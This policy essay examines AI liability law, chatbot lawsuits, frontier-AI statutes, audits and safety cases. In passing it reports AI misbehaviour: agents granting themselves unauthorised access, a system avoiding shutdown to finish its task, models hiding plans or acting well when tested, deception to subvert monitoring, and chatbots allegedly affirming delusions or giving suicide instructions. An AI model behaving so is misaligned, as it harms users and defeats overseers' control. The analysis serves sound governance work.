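Suppose people ask a chatbot how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most want to avoid an overdose, but a few want to cause one. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever someone uses the answer to harm themselves and earns nothing for the overdoses the answer prevents, so it will probably train the chatbot to refuse far too often. Under negligence, the developer pays only if it should not have let the chatbot answer.

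A general rule would also cover ordinary uses. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into somebody's cryptocurrency wallet. He doubts that any court would make the developer pay. People use foundation models for so many purposes that the developer could not foresee all such misuse and would struggle to insure against it.

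Weil replies that if AI development helps people who don't pay for it, the government can reward those benefits separately, through grants, tax credits or prizes, and liability can deal with the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that a subsidy to the developer does not change how its chatbot responds to the question about the medicine. A developer with a large grant still saves money each time its chatbot refuses to answer. To change that, the government would have to pay for particular kinds of answer in particular circumstances, and it is hard to imagine an agency doing this well.

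This answer is convincing for everyday chatbots but weaker for the decisions that worry Weil most, such as whether to release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. A developer makes few such decisions, so a government could more plausibly fund a safer alternative.

Weil's narrower rule depends on a workable definition of "abnormally dangerous". A model that can attack a power grid by itself seems to qualify. A model that finds weaknesses in sophisticated software, or only in simple software, is harder to classify. Ramakrishnan thinks these abilities differ only in their degree of risk, with no natural boundary between them, and negligence law already weighs risk. He adds that dangerous abilities will probably spread to many developers. Under the Restatement (Third), an activity in common usage cannot be abnormally dangerous, so the rule might stop applying as more companies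 create the risk. By then, releasing a model that is good at hacking might also help defenders more than attackers.

A legislature could set the boundary by statute, for instance at a certain score on a test of hacking ability. It would then need a reliable test that developers cannot easily game.

Ramakrishnan also thinks negligence can do more than Weil allows. A court can find that releasing a product at all was careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anybody to use. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had argued in its defence that nobody could have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. The developers he looked at all claimed instead to have taken reasonable precautions. A jury might well punish a developer for arguing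 that the behaviour was unpredictable or unpreventable, and a California statute now prevents defendants from using an AI system's autonomy as a defence.

He points out that judges often relax the standard for proving causation when a defendant was clearly careless. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), the court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident follows, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

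These replies make negligence look more workable. But if a claimant argues that the developer should never have released the model, the jury must weigh all the model's benefits against all its dangers, which is much harder than deciding whether the developer should have taken an inexpensive precaution, such as buying a lock.

### Harm larger than the company

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence also gives better incentives when an accident could bankrupt the developer. He imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets, a model that could cause $200 billion of harm, and a choice of three safety programmes. The last two columns below follow from his figures and assume strict liability, under which the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion.

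| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to everybody | Developer's expected liability | Developer's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million | $205 million |

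The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Suppose instead that the rule is negligence and courts treat the advanced programme as reasonable care. A developer that adopts it spends $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster, so the developer prefers the advanced programme to the basic one.

Ramakrishnan says that negligence also gives the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme. But his figures suggest that the incentive would be too weak, because the programme costs $200 million and a developer that does nothing expects to lose only $100 million. No rule that only takes the developer's assets after a disaster can make this programme worth buying. Weil's punitive damages could help, because the developer would pay for part of the risk in earlier and smaller cases.

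Liability can make a developer more reckless. A developer that has already caused a huge loss may not have to pay until the case ends years later. In the meantime it has little left to lose, so it may gamble on a riskier product that could earn enough to save it.

### The malfunction doctrine

Ramakrishnan proposes a new rule within negligence to solve the proof-of-breach problem. If a claimant shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, the case goes to the jury, which may find the developer careless without further evidence of breach. The claimant still has to prove causation and damage. Products liability has a similar rule for obvious malfunctions, and both resemble *res ipsa loquitur*.

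He suggests two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behaviour that would be seriously unlawful and harmful if a human did it, such as fraud or theft. The second covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation of users or other people. The cleaning robot's behaviour in the server room would probably count as a malfunction only under the second definition, since a human cleaner who carries a bucket into the wrong room has committed no crime.

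The rule would not apply every time somebody is harmed after using a model. Ramakrishnan imagines a lawyer who tells a chatbot that he is researching AI liability and asks how it might respond to a depressed person. The lawyer later uses information from the conversation to kill himself. The chatbot's answer may have contributed to his death, but it was reasonable given what he had told it, so his estate would need other evidence of carelessness. A medical chatbot malfunctions if it invents facts, but not if it suggests a plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

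The doctrine would help most when experts are hard to find. Some independent evaluators have personal ties to the large developers and probably still own shares in them. They also depend on the developers' goodwill for access to new models, so they could lose their work if they testified for a claimant.

Its weak point is the assumption that a flagrant malfunction is strong evidence of carelessness. Ramakrishnan reasons that the developer must have either skipped a precaution that would have revealed the risk or known about the risk and released the model anyway. This seems right if a chatbot often encourages suicidal users. It is doubtful for a failure that happens once in a billion conversations, because even very thorough testing would probably miss it. The jury should therefore hear how often the model fails in this way, as well as how badly it failed in one conversation.

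Ramakrishnan also describes a stronger version of the rule, under which a developer is liable after a malfunction unless it proves that it took reasonable care. This version is harsher on careful developers, but it would encourage safety research, because a developer with no test records would have almost no evidence to show the jury.

Another worry is that claimants who don't have to prove carelessness will stop looking for it. Lawsuits have exposed dangerous products in other industries because lawyers searched company files. Ramakrishnan thinks lawyers would keep searching, because juries award more money when they are angry with a defendant. The complaints against OpenAI offer some support for this.

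### Product liability and the chatbot cases

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was the first major tort suit over a chatbot built on a foundation model. A 14-year-old boy in Florida killed himself after becoming obsessed with a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. In 2025, a federal trial court refused to dismiss the case and treated the chatbot as a product. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the case and four related ones from Florida, Texas, Colorado and New York. The settlement means that no higher court will review the ruling, and other courts do not have to follow it.

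In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in a California state court in August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine claim that ChatGPT was a defective product which gave their son instructions for suicide, and that OpenAI failed to warn them of known dangers. According to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, the company replied in November that Raine had misused the chatbot and broken its terms of service, which forbid users to seek advice on self-harm. OpenAI also said that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The family's lawyer answered that Raine had used the chatbot exactly as OpenAI had programmed it to work.

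Both sides rely on OpenAI's safety tests. The plaintiffs allege that the company squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google product. OpenAI says in its answer that the model passed thorough tests, including tests on users' mental health. A developer's test records can therefore help either side, depending on how much testing the developer did and what the records contain.

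More cases have followed. In one, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. The mother's estate sued in state court, and the son's estate sued in federal court. The mother's case has since been consolidated with a dozen others. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let the son's case continue alongside the mother's. OpenAI's terms-of-service argument against the Raines would be much weaker against the mother's estate, since her son was the one using the chatbot. In October 2026, Tech Justice Law, which represents some of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

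Even if every American court decided that a chatbot is a product, product liability would apply only when somebody sells or distributes it. Negligence can also cover cases where nobody does, such as the theft of a model from a poorly guarded server, or a developer's internal tests like those that led to the Hugging Face breach.

### The European directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, whether sold on a device or provided online, but not free, open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A manufacturer can also be liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

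The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. It makes the same presumption if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once the claimant shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

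The European rule on obvious malfunctions is close to Ramakrishnan's doctrine, but it requires the court to presume a defect until the manufacturer disproves it. His basic version only allows the jury to infer a breach.

Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when they put the product on the market. Individual countries may restrict this defence. The test is what was objectively knowable, so a developer cannot rely on having failed to read the research. Each newly published failure mode therefore makes the defence a little harder for every developer to establish.

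Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for property they use solely for work. The company whose servers the cleaning robot ruined would have to rely on national law.

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made fault claims easier to prove. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The European Commission proposed the directive in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. Fault claims therefore still depend on each country's rules of proof.

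### A proposal to treat an AI system's actions as the company's own

In the summer of 2026, after the Hugging Face breach, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposed a much broader rule. Whoever deploys a model would be liable for its actions as if the deployer had taken them. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even when Claude runs on Google's hardware, and a private person who runs an open model at home would be liable for that model. The rule would cover crimes as well as civil claims, and where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI system had it.

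(One commenter objected to the name. "No-fault" liability usually means a public fund that compensates injured people without a lawsuit, as in New Zealand.)

Most objections were to the criminal part. One commenter accepted that the owner of a dog that bites somebody should pay the medical bills, but not that the law should treat the owner as if he had bitten the victim himself. The post's author replied that an AI system is more like an employee than a dog, and that companies would usually just face a fine. Another commenter then pointed out that prosecutors seldom charge a company over a single crime by a junior employee. If so, treating an AI system like an employee would often lead to no prosecution.

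Commenters also expected companies to adapt. A developer could let customers run its model themselves, which would shift the liability to them and give many more people access to the most dangerous models. Individuals could set up a shell company to deploy a model. And if juries sympathise more with injured people than with very rich companies, developers might face thousands of minor suits, for instance from somebody whose home-built deck collapsed after he followed a chatbot's advice.

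The rule on intent could have a worse effect. The author suggests reading a model's written reasoning to see whether it realised that it was breaking the law. A commenter asked what would happen if the developer had kept no record of that reasoning. Under this rule, the developer would be better off without one. The developer might also train its models to stop writing down incriminating plans, although the Singapore Consensus describes how such training can teach a model to hide its plans instead of giving them up.

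One commenter defended no-fault liability, arguing that negligence liability discourages companies from gathering evidence about their models' risks. Under no-fault liability, a company pays whether or not it knew of a danger, so remaining ignorant does not protect it.

### Why a developer may prefer not to test

Ramakrishnan agrees that a developer that tests carefully can present its tests as proof of reasonable care, but notes that testing also creates a record that claimants can search. If the record shows that the developer knew its model could cause a certain harm, the developer may have to pay punitive damages on top of compensation. Makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentives, but regulators can require chemical companies to test and report. Ramakrishnan thinks no comparable regime governs AI development, which he finds especially worrying because almost everyone else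 depends on the developers to find out what the risks are.

An invented example shows how the choice of rule affects the decision to test. A model has a flaw with a 2% chance of causing $100 million of harm. A test certain to find the flaw costs $1 million, and fixing the flaw costs another $0.5 million.

expected harm = 2% × $100 million = $2 million

cost of finding and fixing the flaw = $1.5 million

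Society gains if the developer runs the test and fixes the flaw. But the developer compares the $1.5 million with what it expects to pay if it never learns of the flaw.

Suppose first that the rule is negligence, and that injured people can prove a breach only 20% of the time. Without testing, the developer's expected liability is 20% × $2 million = $0.4 million, which is low enough that it chooses not to test. If it tested and didn't fix the flaw, its own records would make the breach easy to prove, raising its expected liability to nearly $2 million.

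Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove a breach. A developer that remains ignorant of the risk therefore still faces the full $2 million, so it chooses to test. This is the commenter's argument, and it works with these figures.

But the claimant still has to prove that the model caused the harm. If claimants can do so only half the time, not testing costs the developer an expected $1 million under strict liability, and the developer again does not test.

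Causation will probably be hard to prove in practice. Ramakrishnan compares giving users access to a model through the developer's own servers with publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can keep logs that connect it to a cyberattack. Once the weights are published, anybody can run a private copy, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Publishing the weights thus makes misuse more likely and also harder to prove. Under negligence, the developer at least risks a finding that publication was careless, but under strict liability its care is legally irrelevant, so the difficulty of proof becomes a stronger reason to publish.

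He therefore thinks strict liability is at best a partial solution, and possibly worse than negligence. The example supports the first claim better than the second, because with these figures a developer that does not test expects to pay more under strict liability than under negligence, whatever the chance of proving causation. Strict liability could still discourage research into whether a model has already caused harm, because each finding of harm would lead more directly to a payment.

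The calculation leaves out customers, reputation and conscience, all of which can give a developer reason to test. Ramakrishnan warns against treating these companies as purely selfish, though he sees no reason to think they are much more selfless than other manufacturers.

### Safe harbours, penalties and compulsory tests

A legislature could create a safe harbour for developers that test, either by preventing claimants from using a developer's test results in court or by limiting the damages owed by a developer that ran approved tests and fixed the problems they revealed. American law already has a similar rule for repairs. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a claimant cannot use improvements that a defendant made after an accident to prove that the defendant was negligent before it, partly because admitting such evidence would discourage people from making improvements.

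But in the example, a safe harbour would not change the developer's decision under negligence, because it reduces the penalty for knowing about a flaw without making ignorance more expensive. Even with complete immunity, testing and fixing the flaw would cost $1.5 million, while ignorance costs $0.4 million. Hiding the results would also deprive injured people of their best evidence, which could make ignorance cheaper still. A narrower rule might protect the developer's own report but let claimants run the same test on the same model.

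A safe harbour for meeting a fixed standard has a different cost. Weil favours liability because nobody has to know in advance what makes a model safe. A developer with a safe harbour can stop looking for dangers once it has met the standard. Weil accepts that some safety rules may be useful, but he wants legislatures to state that complying with them does not displace tort claims. (Protection for companies that report an incident early is a separate idea, which belongs with the reporting rules.)

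Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead make ignorance more expensive. A developer that loses a case would pay an additional penalty if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent investigators. After a catastrophe, its directors might have to pay personally, which could deter people who would otherwise let the company go bankrupt and take another job.

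The penalty would have to be very large if injured people rarely win. In the example under negligence, the chance that the harm occurs and the claimant then proves a breach is 2% × 20%, or 0.4%. To bring the cost of ignorance up from $0.4 million to $1.5 million, the penalty would have to be:

$1.1 million / 0.4% = $275 million

This is in addition to the $100 million in compensation. If the malfunction doctrine raised the chance of proving a breach to 60%, ignorance would cost the developer $1.2 million before any penalty, and a $25 million penalty would be enough. The two reforms therefore work better together. Neither would do much about a harm so large that compensation alone would bankrupt the developer.

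Under compulsory testing, the state can act before an accident happens. Suppose an inspector visits half of all developers and fines those that have not run the test. A fine of a little over $2.2 million would be enough to make testing worthwhile, even if injured people could still prove a breach only 20% of the time. A developer that finds the flaw then has good reason to spend the $0.5 million to fix it, because its records would otherwise expose it to nearly $2 million in expected liability. Part of the effect of compulsory testing therefore depends on tort law, and would be lost if a safe harbour kept the results out of court.

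Ramakrishnan has moved towards this view. In a 2024 *Wall Street Journal* article, he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI, and that detailed regulation might be premature because dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. In 2026, he wrote that these capabilities were appearing. He now wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to let officials or independent experts check that they do it properly.

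The inspector's job in the example is easy because there is only one test and it always finds the flaw. If a legislature merely orders developers to "test for serious risks", a developer can comply by running a cheap test that is unlikely to find anything.

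## Preventive rules and the technical knowledge they rely on

A legislature that orders developers to test for serious risks has to decide how specific the requirement should be. It can prescribe a particular measure, set a result that the system must reach, or require developers to choose their own way of managing the risk and document it.

For the cleaning robot, a rule that prescribes a measure might require a sealed water tank. A rule that sets a result might allow at most one spill per 10,000 hours of work and let the maker choose how to meet that limit. A risk-management rule would require the maker to list the damage its robot could do, choose precautions, write them down and follow them.

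Regulators should not require sealed tanks unless they know that sealed tanks prevent spills. They can limit spills without knowing this, but an inspector must be able to estimate a new robot's spill rate before it goes on sale. A risk-management rule can work even if regulators know neither, because the maker has to supply both kinds of knowledge. Its weakness is that a maker can comply without ever considering spills in server rooms.

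Legislators usually don't know which precautions work for frontier models or how to measure the results, so they have mostly chosen to require risk management. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends such laws, arguing that the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. California first considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, which was vetoed. According to the law firm ZwillGen, it would have required safety procedures before training, annual outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53, which California later passed, contains none of these requirements.

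| Law | Kind of rule | Main technical concept | Who decides what is enough | Does a reliable test exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Result, without a number | Accuracy and robustness | Usually the provider, guided by European standards | For familiar conditions, often; for unfamiliar ones, no |
| EU Code of Practice | Risk management | Loss of control and three other risks | The developer, under review by the EU's AI Office | Only for some of the abilities involved |
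| California SB 53 | Risk management | Catastrophic risk, including a model that evades control | The developer, in its own framework | Only for some of the abilities involved |
| New York RAISE Act | Risk management | Catastrophic risk | The developer, with a state office overseeing it | Only for some of the abilities involved |
| Illinois SB 315 | Risk management with a yearly audit | Compliance with the developer's safety duties | An independent auditor checks the developer's compliance | For kept promises, yes; for a safe model, no |

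### Accuracy and robustness in the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity for as long as they are in use. These systems include software that ranks job applicants or helps to run an electricity supply. The requirement starts in December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and in August 2028 for those built into products that other EU safety laws cover.

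Some of the wording in Article 15 comes straight from machine learning research. The article mentions data poisoning (tampering with training data), adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) and feedback loops (in which a system that keeps learning after its release learns from its own biased output). Robustness means resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which overlaps with resilience to distributional shift.

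The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppose a provider tests recruitment software on 10,000 old applications to banks, and the software agrees with experienced recruiters 94% of the time. A hospital then buys the software to choose nurses. Applications for nursing jobs differ from those for bank jobs, and this distributional shift makes the 94% figure an unreliable guide to how the software will do with nurses. Agreeing with recruiters is also only a proxy for choosing good employees.

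Resistance to deliberate attacks is even harder to demonstrate. A provider can show that its system withstands known attacks, but researchers regularly break defences that looked sound when they were published.

For most high-risk systems, the provider does the assessment itself. If it follows the harmonised European standards, officials presume it complies, so the engineers who write those standards largely decide what "appropriate" means. The standards were late, which was a main reason the EU postponed the duty from August 2026. The Act also requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, so its drafters evidently knew they were asking for a result nobody could yet measure well.

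### The EU code and the American safety frameworks

The EU regulates the most powerful general-purpose models through risk management. Developers can show that they meet the Act's duties by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2024 and 2025. Yoshua Bengio, who helped plan the first Singapore Consensus, chaired the working group on technical mitigations.

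The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The developer defines levels of risk in advance, mostly by what a model can do, and says which levels it will accept. It then tests the model, adds safeguards and explains to the AI Office why the remaining risk is acceptable. Officials can question the explanation, but the code sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk.

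Signatories also have to describe how they intend a model to behave, as Alan Chan notes in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a policy brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). After an accident, investigators can compare the model's behaviour with this description.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require any developer to publish a safety framework if it trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. California's framework must describe which national and international standards the developer uses, how it assesses its risk thresholds and what mitigations it applies, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes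 New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). New York's must also cover decisions to release a model, outside evaluation and the security of model weights, according to a guide to the RAISE Act in the National Law Review.

Neither statute specifies where a developer should set its thresholds. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let California's Attorney General make rules about the law's key definitions. The final text only has the Department of Technology recommend changes for the legislature to make, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

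The developer must follow its own framework. New York can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and failing to follow the framework counts as a violation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue.

Such penalties can also reward vagueness. Suppose one developer promises four weeks of outside testing before every release, while its competitor promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". If both release a model after one week of testing, only the first has broken its framework. Publishing the frameworks partly counteracts this, because customers, journalists and regulators can compare the two promises.

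### Loss of control, from research paper to statute

In their 2016 agenda, Russell and colleagues used the heading "control" for people's ability to correct a system after it has started to operate. They worried that a system that chooses whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it cannot complete the task once it is off. This is true even if nobody has programmed it to want to survive. The cleaning robot, for example, might keep away from the person with the remote control so that it can finish cleaning the floor.

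The EU code includes loss of control as a category of risk and describes it as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It lists possible causes that safety researchers would recognise, such as deception, self-replication and a model's resistance to changes in its goals.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will contribute to a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the statutory text. One way a model can contribute to such a disaster is by evading the control of its developer or user, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains.

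The size requirement makes the statute narrower than the research. Many of the agents in METR's catalogue gave themselves access rights that nobody had granted them. Researchers see each case as a small loss of control and a warning about larger ones, but a framework under SB 53 has to address such behaviour only if it could lead to a disaster. The word "foreseeable" also raises the familiar question from negligence law of whether the danger that must be foreseeable is loss of control in general or the particular trick that a model used.

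Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the definition of these incidents is more closely related to safety research. According to an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it includes loss of control that causes death or injury, and deception that a model uses to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The deception counts even if it hurts nobody, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

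California requires a developer to publish a framework with its thresholds and, before it releases a new model, a summary of its assessments. The developer must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using its models internally. It does not have to prove that people can always stop the model. In Europe, the developer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a heavier burden if officials read the argument closely.

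Engineers can test some of the abilities involved, such as whether a model can break out of a sandbox, copy itself to another server or obtain computing power. They know much less about when a model with these abilities would use them. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), whose contributors come from universities, government bodies and companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, concludes that the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks are still not understood well enough. A model may also behave well in a test because it has recognised that it is being tested. A threshold based on ability is therefore easier to check than one based on likely behaviour, but it becomes less informative once the most capable models have crossed it.

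### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators of nuclear power and railways have used them for decades. Britain began to require them from operators of offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire of 1988, which killed 167 people. The operator has to explain why its platform is acceptably safe, and the regulator looks for gaps in the explanation. Of the laws above, the EU code comes closest to this, by requiring developers to justify the remaining risk.

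*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes several arguments that an AI developer could make. The developer can argue that its model is unable to cause a disaster, whatever the model tries. If the model could cause one, the developer can argue that its safeguards would stop the model, or that the model is trustworthy and would not try.

Inability is the easiest argument to make, and it worked reasonably well for models that could hardly finish a long task, but it is a poor argument for a model that has already got out of a test environment. Trustworthiness is the hardest to argue because it requires evidence about what a model would do in situations its developer cannot safely create.

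An invented example shows what an argument from safeguards would have to prove. A company lets a model write code on its servers while a second system monitors every action. Testers act as a disobedient model and try 300 times to get round the restrictions, and the monitor catches every attempt. By the 3/n rule, the company can be 95% confident that the monitor misses less than about 1% of such attempts.

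Take the miss rate to be 1%. If the model makes 100 independent attempts and nobody responds to the alarms, the chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

If the company shuts the model down at the first alarm, an attempt can get through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 1% chance of happening. The monitor is the same in both cases, so much of the safety case depends on whether somebody responds to the alarm, even at night. Uber's crash shows that a person with the power to intervene may be looking at a phone.

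The company would also have to prove that its testers were at least as inventive as the model and that the model's attempts are independent. If a thousand copies of the model find the same weakness, the monitor may miss all of their attempts. These two claims are the weakest part of the argument, and no standard test exists for either.

Safety cases can also fail through ordinary mistakes and complacency. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and that the people who prepared it had largely assumed the aircraft was safe. A developer that wants to release an AI model next month could easily do the same. The best protection is to have the safety case reviewed by someone who knows enough to challenge it and has nothing to lose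 by doing so.

### Outside assessors

Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, resembles SB 53 but requires an audit every year, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. OpenAI endorsed the law. Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie describes the audits, which begin in 2028, as compliance audits. An auditor can fairly easily check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but complying with the law doesn't establish that those were the right tests, which is a scientific question.

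Financial auditors have a similar job, but they work with accounting standards that took a long time to develop. AI auditing is far from having such standards, as California's AB 1405 shows. The state will open a register of AI auditors by January 2029, and after that only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards, but only "to the extent appropriate standards are available", according to the text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They must also list what they could not assess and any important gaps in their access.

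The law's independence rules are moderately strict. Auditors may not check their own work or look for a job with the company during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from joining the company for a year afterwards, but the signed text does not.

Governor Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert assessors, called independent verification organisations. The Government Operations Agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria, and it must consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. An assessor may charge the company it assesses, but the fee may not depend on the result.

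The June 2026 draft of SB 813 was more ambitious than the signed law. A state commission would have written safety standards, and assessors would have had to verify that a system's level of risk was appropriate for its purpose, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The signed law instead requires assessors to show expertise in assessing risks and choosing methods to measure them, but it doesn't set a safety result that systems must achieve.

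SB 813 also does not require anyone to hire an assessor. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office calls the framework voluntary, so California will regulate AI auditors before it requires frontier developers to use them.

An early draft of SB 813 offered developers a reward for taking part. If an approved body had certified a model, courts would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and the injured person would have had to prove otherwise (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The signed version contains no such presumption. Under it, an audit that follows the chosen standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 has no clause on a defence in court either.

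A developer can therefore tell a jury that it had an audit, but the audit does not protect it from liability. AB 1405 also requires the auditor to describe the results and any deficiencies, and to keep the evidence for at least ten years. Those records could help a claimant, so a developer that suspects a problem may find it safer not to order an audit, for the same reason that it may prefer not to run its own tests. Illinois avoids this difficulty by making the audit compulsory.

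At the federal level, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence carries no penalty, and a company that ignores it breaks no law. Tam counts it among the administration's voluntary, industry-led safeguards.

Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would be more binding. The bill, which it shared privately with members of Congress, would make the largest developers test their models for serious risks and publish safety plans, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Outside evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly review each developer and its models. Under the policy framework on which Anthropic based the bill, evaluators would see an unredacted risk report, use the developer's most capable models and publish any disagreements with the report's conclusions.

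Under the draft, as Baker Botts describes it, the government could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that a disaster is foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would have to cost over $1 billion, or kill or badly injure more than 50 people, and it would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.

The draft bill would require officials to prove that a model is dangerous, but the developer would hold much of the evidence, and there is no settled way to measure the chance of an escape. By contrast, an aircraft manufacturer has to show that its design is safe before passengers board. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in June 2026 that regulators should treat frontier models like aircraft and block those that do not meet high safety standards. The draft would also override some state laws on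 risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could remove some of developers' duties while adding others.

### Who writes the standard

Critics of these laws say that developers in effect write their own standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that California has no systematic way to check whether a company keeps its commitments, so the Attorney General has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and his own suspicions. The group quotes Newsom, who signed the law, as saying that it "does a little, not enough".

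*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that AI companies still hold much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 lets them design their own precautions, and in return they must disclose evidence that officials can check and use to write better rules. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned after he vetoed SB 1047.

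Singer and colleagues wrote their report a year after SB 53 passed, to guide the officials who implement it. They call the law a critical first step, based on what legislators can learn from it rather than on accidents it has prevented. They want California to get better at evaluating models, and they think officials still have to decide how detailed a framework should be.

Verification requires people with the technical skill to do it. The World Internet Conference compared 24 countries and found most of them better prepared in institutions than in technical evaluation and verification. The later careers of the Carnegie report's contributors show how scarce such people are. One now works at Anthropic, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. Another contributor, Michael Chen, joined the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' risk summaries under SB 53.

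The reply is stronger on how to test a model, where developers have the most experience, than on how much risk other people should have to accept. An engineer may be able to estimate that a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, but that skill gives the engineer no special authority to decide that the chance is low enough. Legislatures make that kind of decision for dams and medicines, and they could set a limit for AI models now and leave the method of measurement open. The limit would be hard to enforce until measurements improved, but developers would at least have to explain why they thought their models met it.

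Gaps in technical knowledge are also a poor reason to leave out precautions that researchers already understand, such as the routine monitoring that could have caught METR's 44 incidents. A legislature does not have to understand how a model reasons to require that developers monitor their agents, keep the logs and have somebody on duty who can stop the agents.

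## Which AI incidents the law requires to be reported

A developer that monitors its agents and keeps the logs will eventually find something alarming in them. Whether the developer must report it depends on how the law defines an incident, and most legal definitions require harm.

### Definitions that require harm

In 2024 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defined an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Harm includes injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, damage to property, communities or the environment, and violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labour or intellectual property rights. Because the definition includes "use", it covers misuse as well as accidents. The cleaning robot's flooding of the servers would be an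 incident because it damages property, but the near miss, in which the water stops a metre short, would not be, because it causes no harm.

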